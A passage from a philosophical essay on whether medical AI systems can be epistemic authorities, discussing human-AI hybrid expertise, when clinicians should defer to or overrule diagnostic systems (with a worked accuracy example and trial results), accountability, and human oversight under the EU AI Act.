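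Their conclusion is also broader than their argument. A system could be an authority on a factual question, such as whether a bone is broken, without being an authority on treatment. The argument fits language models less well, because they can offer causal explanations. To apply it to them, one would have to show that these explanations are unreliable or that they do not count as the model's own knowledge.

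But causal knowledge can affect accuracy itself. A system might learn to associate pneumonia with images from one type of scanner because a hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. The system would do well in that hospital but badly in one that uses the scanner for everybody. A doctor who knows that scanners do not cause pneumonia can see the problem in advance. This gives doctors a reason to limit a system's authority to the conditions in which people have tested it, but not to deny that it has any.

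### The analogy with human experts

Much of the case for AI authority rests on an analogy with human experts. A patient reasonably trusts an oncologist whose reasoning they cannot follow, so perhaps people should trust an accurate but opaque AI system in the same way. The philosopher Eloïse Boisseau rejects the analogy. In her 2026 article *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, she disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both epistemic "black boxes" to which non-experts owe the same blind trust. In a symposium talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people "unscrupulously" present AI systems as making decisions and issuing diagnoses.

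Boisseau has a point about opacity. An astrologer's reasoning may also be impossible to follow, but that is no reason to trust it. We trust oncologists despite their opacity because of other evidence, such as their qualifications and other oncologists' ability to follow and criticise their work. With some AI systems, nobody can follow the reasoning. Opacity therefore does not support Lange's case for AI authority, but it does not defeat the case either if there is good evidence that the system is accurate.

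Majszak and Sartori reply to Boisseau by defending the analogy as a claim about authority, not expertise. If they are right, many differences between experts and machines don't matter. For example, it is irrelevant that a program never went to medical school unless this makes its verdicts less trustworthy. But their reply does not fully answer Boisseau's objection, because the claim she disputes is also about trust. Even if nobody calls the machine an expert, it remains an open question whether people should trust it as they trust a doctor.

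Majszak and Sartori also argue that AI is a new kind of case because it can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This claim is bolder than their defence of the analogy needs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, uses the comparison more cautiously, as a model, which can be useful without being literally true. The model treats AI systems as testifiers because they work like human experts, advisers or peers in some situations, so old questions about testimony have counterparts for AI.

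Ferrario and colleagues would agree with Majszak and Sartori that authority and expertise are separate questions, since Ferrario and colleagues give a different answer to each. They would reject the suggestion that an instrument can be an expert. They seem closer to Boisseau on trust, because they hold that discussions of trust in AI should be about the hybrid of human and machine, not the machine alone.

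### Being an authority and being treated as one

People can treat a source as an authority when it is not one, or ignore one that is. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) study how psychological, contextual and sociotechnical factors affect how people attribute authority to AI. They use "algority", short for algorithmic authority, for the perceived legitimacy of AI systems over human judgment in matters of knowledge. Their user study combines standardised psychometric scales for attitudes and traits with assessments of the context in which people use AI. Earlier research had pointed to people's trust in automation, how well they think a system performs, and their moral outlook.

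Studies like this can show who defers to AI and when, but a high algority score is not evidence that a system deserves deference. To show that, one would have to compare the system's accuracy with that of the people who defer to it.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out, makes people more likely to see the model as human-like and superior in knowledge, and to defer to it. This could happen even if the written reasoning didn't improve the answers. The paper's standard for legitimate authority is that people understand well enough what a technology can and cannot do. That is a useful condition for trusting a system wisely, but it seems to concern the users more than the system. For example, an excellent diagnostic program can diagnose patients just as well after a doctor who knows nothing about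 it joins the hospital.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite studies in which healthcare professionals were wary of handing authority to AI tools. They also report that NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service, approved a skin cancer detection system that can work autonomously. So an institution may give a system considerable authority even if many clinicians are reluctant to do so.

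Ferrario and colleagues worry mainly about excessive deference, and they note that language models can simulate being an authority. In their workshop paper, they propose extending an existing transparency framework, under which users learn who did what with an AI system, when, and why. They would add which roles and personality traits are justified for the system, and which ones its users attribute to it. Companies could publish lists of suitable and unsuitable roles, and software could warn users who seem to be treating a chatbot as something it is not. This would help someone who mistakes a support chatbot for a psychiatrist. But whoever decides whether "authority" is a suitable role would need to know what weak authority is and where a system has it.

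## The human and the AI system as one expert, and what this means for deference and oversight

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine say that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking has "appropriated" it. They argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that the resulting hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Their argument combines distributed cognition, a theory about where thinking happens, with Croce's account of how a group can be an expert.

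### Thinking with other people and with tools

According to distributed cognition, a single thinking process can extend over several people and their tools. *How systemic cognition enables epistemic engineering* mentions Edwin Hutchins's example of a crew bringing a ship into port. The crew combine their beliefs, observations and instruments, and nobody controls the whole process. The philosopher Ronald Giere similarly described the Hubble telescope as part of a system of people and machines that produces knowledge about the universe.

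But sharing a process does not necessarily make the participants a single knower. Giere held that only the people in such a system are agents, because only they can take responsibility when something goes wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine therefore need a further step, which they adapt from Croce's work on groups.

Croce, in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, counts a group as an expert in a field if it has more true beliefs about the field than most agents do and has research-oriented abilities. A group can know something that none of its members knows. Croce imagines engineers testing a new material for drones. Each runs one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines them and predicts that the material is resilient enough. The team knows this because its members have jointly committed to the project and to accepting its results.

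Groups can have intellectual virtues in a similar way. Croce, following Miranda Fricker, holds that the members must jointly commit to a virtue's motive, or in some cases only to its goal, and the group must reliably achieve that goal. Biologists who are stubborn at home can form an open-minded team if they commit to reconsidering their theories when the evidence goes against them, and reliably do so.

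A doctor and a diagnostic system are not a group in this sense, because the system cannot commit to anything. Even in the drone example, the computer is the team's tool, not a member. The simplest way to adapt the account is to require commitment only from the human. The doctor commits to being thorough, and the pair is reliably thorough, partly because the system checks the corners of every image even at the end of a night shift.

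Understanding is harder to transfer to the pair. Croce's collective account uses true belief instead, because extending understanding to groups is complicated. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine cannot easily do the same, since a lack of understanding is one of their two reasons for denying that AI systems are experts. If they dropped the requirement for the pair, they would be holding the AI system to a stricter standard than the team it belongs to. So the understanding presumably has to come from the human. But a doctor can understand lung disease very well without knowing why the system flagged a particular shadow. The pair then seems to understand the diagnosis only as far as she can connect it to what she knows about the patient.

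### What appropriation asks of the human

A person must do more than use an AI system to appropriate it, since otherwise everyone with a chatbot would be part of an expert. Philosophers disagree about when a tool becomes part of someone's thinking. In "The Extended Mind", which Ferrario, Facchini and Termine cite, Andy Clark and David Chalmers require, among other things, that the person accept what the tool delivers more or less automatically, as people do with their own memories. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard instead require that the person be able to respond if something goes wrong.

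Two radiologists might use the same fracture detector, which its makers developed on scans of adults. One knows that growth plates in children's bones can look like fracture lines, and that the system often confuses the two. She takes its alarms seriously for adults but checks them carefully for children. Her colleague copies whatever the system reports into the patient's file. Clark and Chalmers's condition implies that he has made the system part of his thinking more completely than she has, while Palermos and Pritchard's implies that only she has made it part of hers. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine need something closer to the second condition, because otherwise the users who trust the system most uncritically would count as the best at appropriating it.

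*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán 2026) gives a fuller picture of good use through the example of a dermatologist who uses a system to classify skin images. She checks how uncertain the system is, reviews cases where she and the system disagree, asks colleagues when its output conflicts with clinical knowledge, and takes courses. Her clinic regularly compares the accuracy of the system, the clinic's dermatologists, and the two together. Much of the competence in this example belongs to the clinic, and a doctor working alone would struggle to learn where a system fails.

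Medical experience doesn't guarantee this competence. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a mammography study in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Trainees are generally more likely than experts to follow incorrect AI advice, but experts were just as susceptible when the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a correct finding.

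### Who should defer to whom

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine conclude that any obligation to believe concerns the hybrid agent, meaning the doctor and the AI system together. Bjerring and Busch put the obligation on the doctor, but if the hybrid agent is the authority, she is part of it and can hardly defer to it. The people who might have to defer are her patients, or the general practitioner who referred them to her.

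If appropriating a system would make the doctor's diagnoses much more accurate, refusing to learn how to use it would still be hard to justify to her patients. She would then have an obligation to use the system well, which is more demanding than an obligation to agree with it.

In their 2026 paper, Ferrario and colleagues state more exactly that a third party, such as a patient, is justified in accepting a prediction from a human and an AI system if and only if it comes from a reliable interaction between them. The system does not have to be reliable by itself. They give the example of Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free language model that often makes plausible mistakes. He makes it show alternative calculations, tests extreme cases and checks the results against his textbook. A classmate who copies Jack's homework has some reason to believe the answers, though she would have more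 if someone had tested the model properly.

Conversely, the same paper allows that if a system were perfect at a task, a human who simply deferred to it could still be part of a reliable interaction. This is sensible, but it makes the hybrid expert less important. A patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis needs the process behind it to be reliable, which it may be even if the doctor has appropriated nothing.

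### When the doctor adds nothing

If the doctor does not make the system's answers any more accurate, the doctor seems only to relay them. The "hybrid authority" would then get its authority from the system, and patients would have as much reason to believe the system directly.

Recent experiments strongly support this objection. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on written descriptions of complex kidney cases. Some clinicians received fixed suggestions from a language model, while the others worked without AI or other reference sources. Clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the suggestions, compared with 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1% on the same cases. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a correct answer, which suggests that they scored below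 GPT-5 mainly because they didn't adopt good suggestions.

This result is not unusual. The same article cites a trial by Everett and colleagues (dated 2026 in *AI Consilium*, 2026). Doctors scored 85% when they used AI for a first opinion, 82% when they used it for a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-AI teams often did better than humans alone but, on average, did not beat whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. On prediction tasks, the teams did significantly worse than the better of the two.

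Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI because they trust it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance brought no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave its output less weight than they should have.

*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* contains a possible counterexample. Averaging the AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence gave an accuracy of 98.1%, while the AI alone averaged 97%. But the higher figure comes from one external dataset and the lower one from several, so they are hard to compare. Even if the gain is real, a formula combined the two estimates, so the gain shows that the clinicians' judgments contained useful information, not that the clinicians had appropriated the system.

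The trials with written cases put everything relevant on the page, which the model can read as well as a doctor can. They therefore cannot measure what a doctor learns by examining the patient or noticing that an answer sounds evasive. In reading scans, however, there is often less of this extra information to find.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine could reply that expertise requires more than accuracy. On their account, the clinicians in the kidney trial could be experts and GPT-5 could not, even though GPT-5 was right more often. That reply is consistent, but it does not settle the question of authority. A patient who knew only these results and had to choose between the pair's diagnosis and the model's should choose the model's.

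### Someone to answer for the result

A different reply is that trust requires someone who can be held accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the fact that scientists cannot check most of what their collaborators do, so they have to trust them to follow accepted procedures and document their work honestly. This is more than the reliance we place on an instrument, which can disappoint us by failing but cannot betray us, because it has no responsibilities.

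Scientists also use instruments they do not understand. According to Koskinen, this is acceptable as long as somebody else understands them, takes responsibility for them and deserves trust. On this view, a doctor working with an AI system contributes something even if she does not make the diagnosis more accurate, because the pair then includes someone who can answer for it.

But Koskinen doubts that a human and an opaque AI system together meet the standard, because nobody can take fully informed responsibility for a system whose reasoning not even its developers can follow. Palermos and Pritchard's requirement that the human be able to notice problems does not solve this. Koskinen mentions a printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture as a toaster. A scientist will notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may well miss an equally serious mistake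 that looks less silly.

Defenders of the hybrid agent can point out that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that science does not accept a hunch as a justification. A scientist who has a hunch must give public reasons that others can examine, while an AI system may give a verdict without any. This explains why opacity does little harm to PSI's proof, which other people can check line by line, but matters more for a verdict on a scan, which may be supported only by the system's track record.

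Koskinen's standard seems too strict for medicine. A doctor can answer for whether anyone tested the system on patients like hers, whether she used it as intended, and whether she looked at the scan herself. That covers much of what patients could reasonably complain about, though she still cannot explain the system's reasoning to them.

The bigger problem is that someone can be accountable for a judgment without being an expert. An insurer who promises to pay for every wrong diagnosis is accountable for the diagnoses but may know nothing about medicine. Koskinen's argument gives us a reason to want a responsible person in the pair, but it does not show that the pair knows more than the system does. The spokesman objection therefore remains, even if the human is liable.

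The 2026 paper by Ferrario and colleagues gives accountability a smaller role. It uses computational reliabilism, the theory that people may accept a computer's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Koskinen had criticised an earlier version for ignoring responsibility. The new paper treats clear responsibility for outcomes as one sign among many that an interaction is reliable, and so as evidence of accuracy. Koskinen considers it a condition of trust in its own right.

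### When to follow the system and when to overrule it

None of this settles what a doctor should do when she and the system disagree. On Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, the system's verdict would replace her own reasons, but Lange thinks the standard objections to the thesis become more serious with AI. Authorities can overlook reasons that a layperson has, and users may wrongly assume that such a successful system has already considered theirs. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and an AI system shows fewer signs of being one because it does not hesitate or visibly contradict itself. Someone who gives up her own reasons also usually gets the authority's reasons in exchange, but many AI systems provide only a verdict.

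Some of these objections are stronger than others. The objection about hesitation applies better to a fracture detector than to a language model, whose output can express doubt and contradict itself at length.

Under Lange's alternative, which he calls a total evidence view, the doctor's own reasons still count. In practice, a user should follow a system with an established record unless the question falls outside the area where people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

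This rule looks a lot like pre-emption with exceptions, since in ordinary cases the doctor does what the system says. An example with numbers shows where the two differ. Suppose that an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
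| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

They disagree in 260 cases, or 26%, and the AI is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If the doctor always follows the AI, she gets 900 cases right. By overruling it, she can gain some of the 80 cases in which only she is right, but she can also lose some of the 180 in which only the AI is right. Overruling therefore helps only if the share of the 80 cases she gains is more than 2.25 times (180/80) the share of the 180 she loses. If she overrules the AI in 50% of the 80 cases and 10% of the 180, she gains 40 cases and loses 18, which brings her to 922 correct, or 92.2%.

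A doctor who discards her own reading, as pre-emption requires, has to be 90% confident in the AI's answer in every case. If she takes her reading into account, she can be 97% confident when she and the AI agree and 69% confident when they disagree. She follows the AI either way, but when they disagree she has a good reason to order another test. So even a doctor who never overrules the AI can help by identifying cases that need a closer look.

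In one proposal for breast cancer screening, the AI replaces the second radiologist only when it agrees with the first, and another radiologist reads the remaining cases. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 examinations in which this maintained screening performance and reduced second human readings by up to 87%. The proposal only partly answers the spokesman objection, because another AI system that makes different mistakes could provide the same warning.

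The example favours the doctor by assuming that her errors are independent of the AI's, when a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. If she also got wrong half of the cases the AI got wrong, she would have to catch the AI's errors at more than three times the rate at which she wrongly overruled its correct answers.

It is unclear whether real doctors are this discerning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came without a supporting citation, they resisted 92% of incorrect advice but adopted only 34% of correct advice in cases they had got wrong. With a citation, they adopted 77% of the correct advice but resisted only 35% of the incorrect advice. These rates give ratios of about 1.4 and 1.5, well below 2.25. At these rates, the doctor in the example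 would be right about 85% or 89% of the time, so she would do better to always follow the AI. This is only an illustration, because the study used a different model and different questions, but it suggests that the citations mostly made physicians more compliant, not better at telling good advice from bad.

Lange's exceptions could help because doctors who follow them overrule a system for a specific reason, not whenever they feel sure. Applying them takes the kind of knowledge that appropriation requires. The radiologist who knows about growth plates, unlike her colleague, can recognise that a child's wrist is outside the system's area. Lange also argues that doctors must maintain their skills to notice such problems, which is a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral responsibility.

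Many medical decisions are not yes-or-no questions. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor prefers close monitoring, and the patient is afraid of bleeding again. The medical evidence is mixed, and each recommendation may be partly right. Neither an accuracy score nor a rule about deference can settle how much weight to give the patient's fear.

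### What the EU asks of human overseers

Pozzi and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act among the rules and guidelines that call for humans to be able to overrule AI systems. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for problems, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

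These duties do not yet bind the makers of most diagnostic systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied them from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than to high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

Article 14 describes knowledge close to what appropriation requires, and the radiologist who knows about growth plates has that knowledge. But the article concerns what overseers are able to do, not whether they do it. Her colleague could have the same training and the same power to overrule the system, and still copy every result into the file. He would be a legally qualified overseer without having appropriated anything.

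Article 14 also places the human outside the system, as its supervisor, whereas Ferrario, Facchini and Termine treat the two as one agent whose performance we can assess. Their approach leads us to ask whether the human improves the result, but the article doesn't require evidence of this. An overseer who overrules a good system too often can comply with Article 14 and still make diagnoses worse. Ferrario and colleagues do not want regulators to demand that every pair outperform both the human and the system working alone, since that would reward small gains regardless of what it took to achieve them. They recommend that institutions monitor how the human and the system perform together over time and check again after each update.
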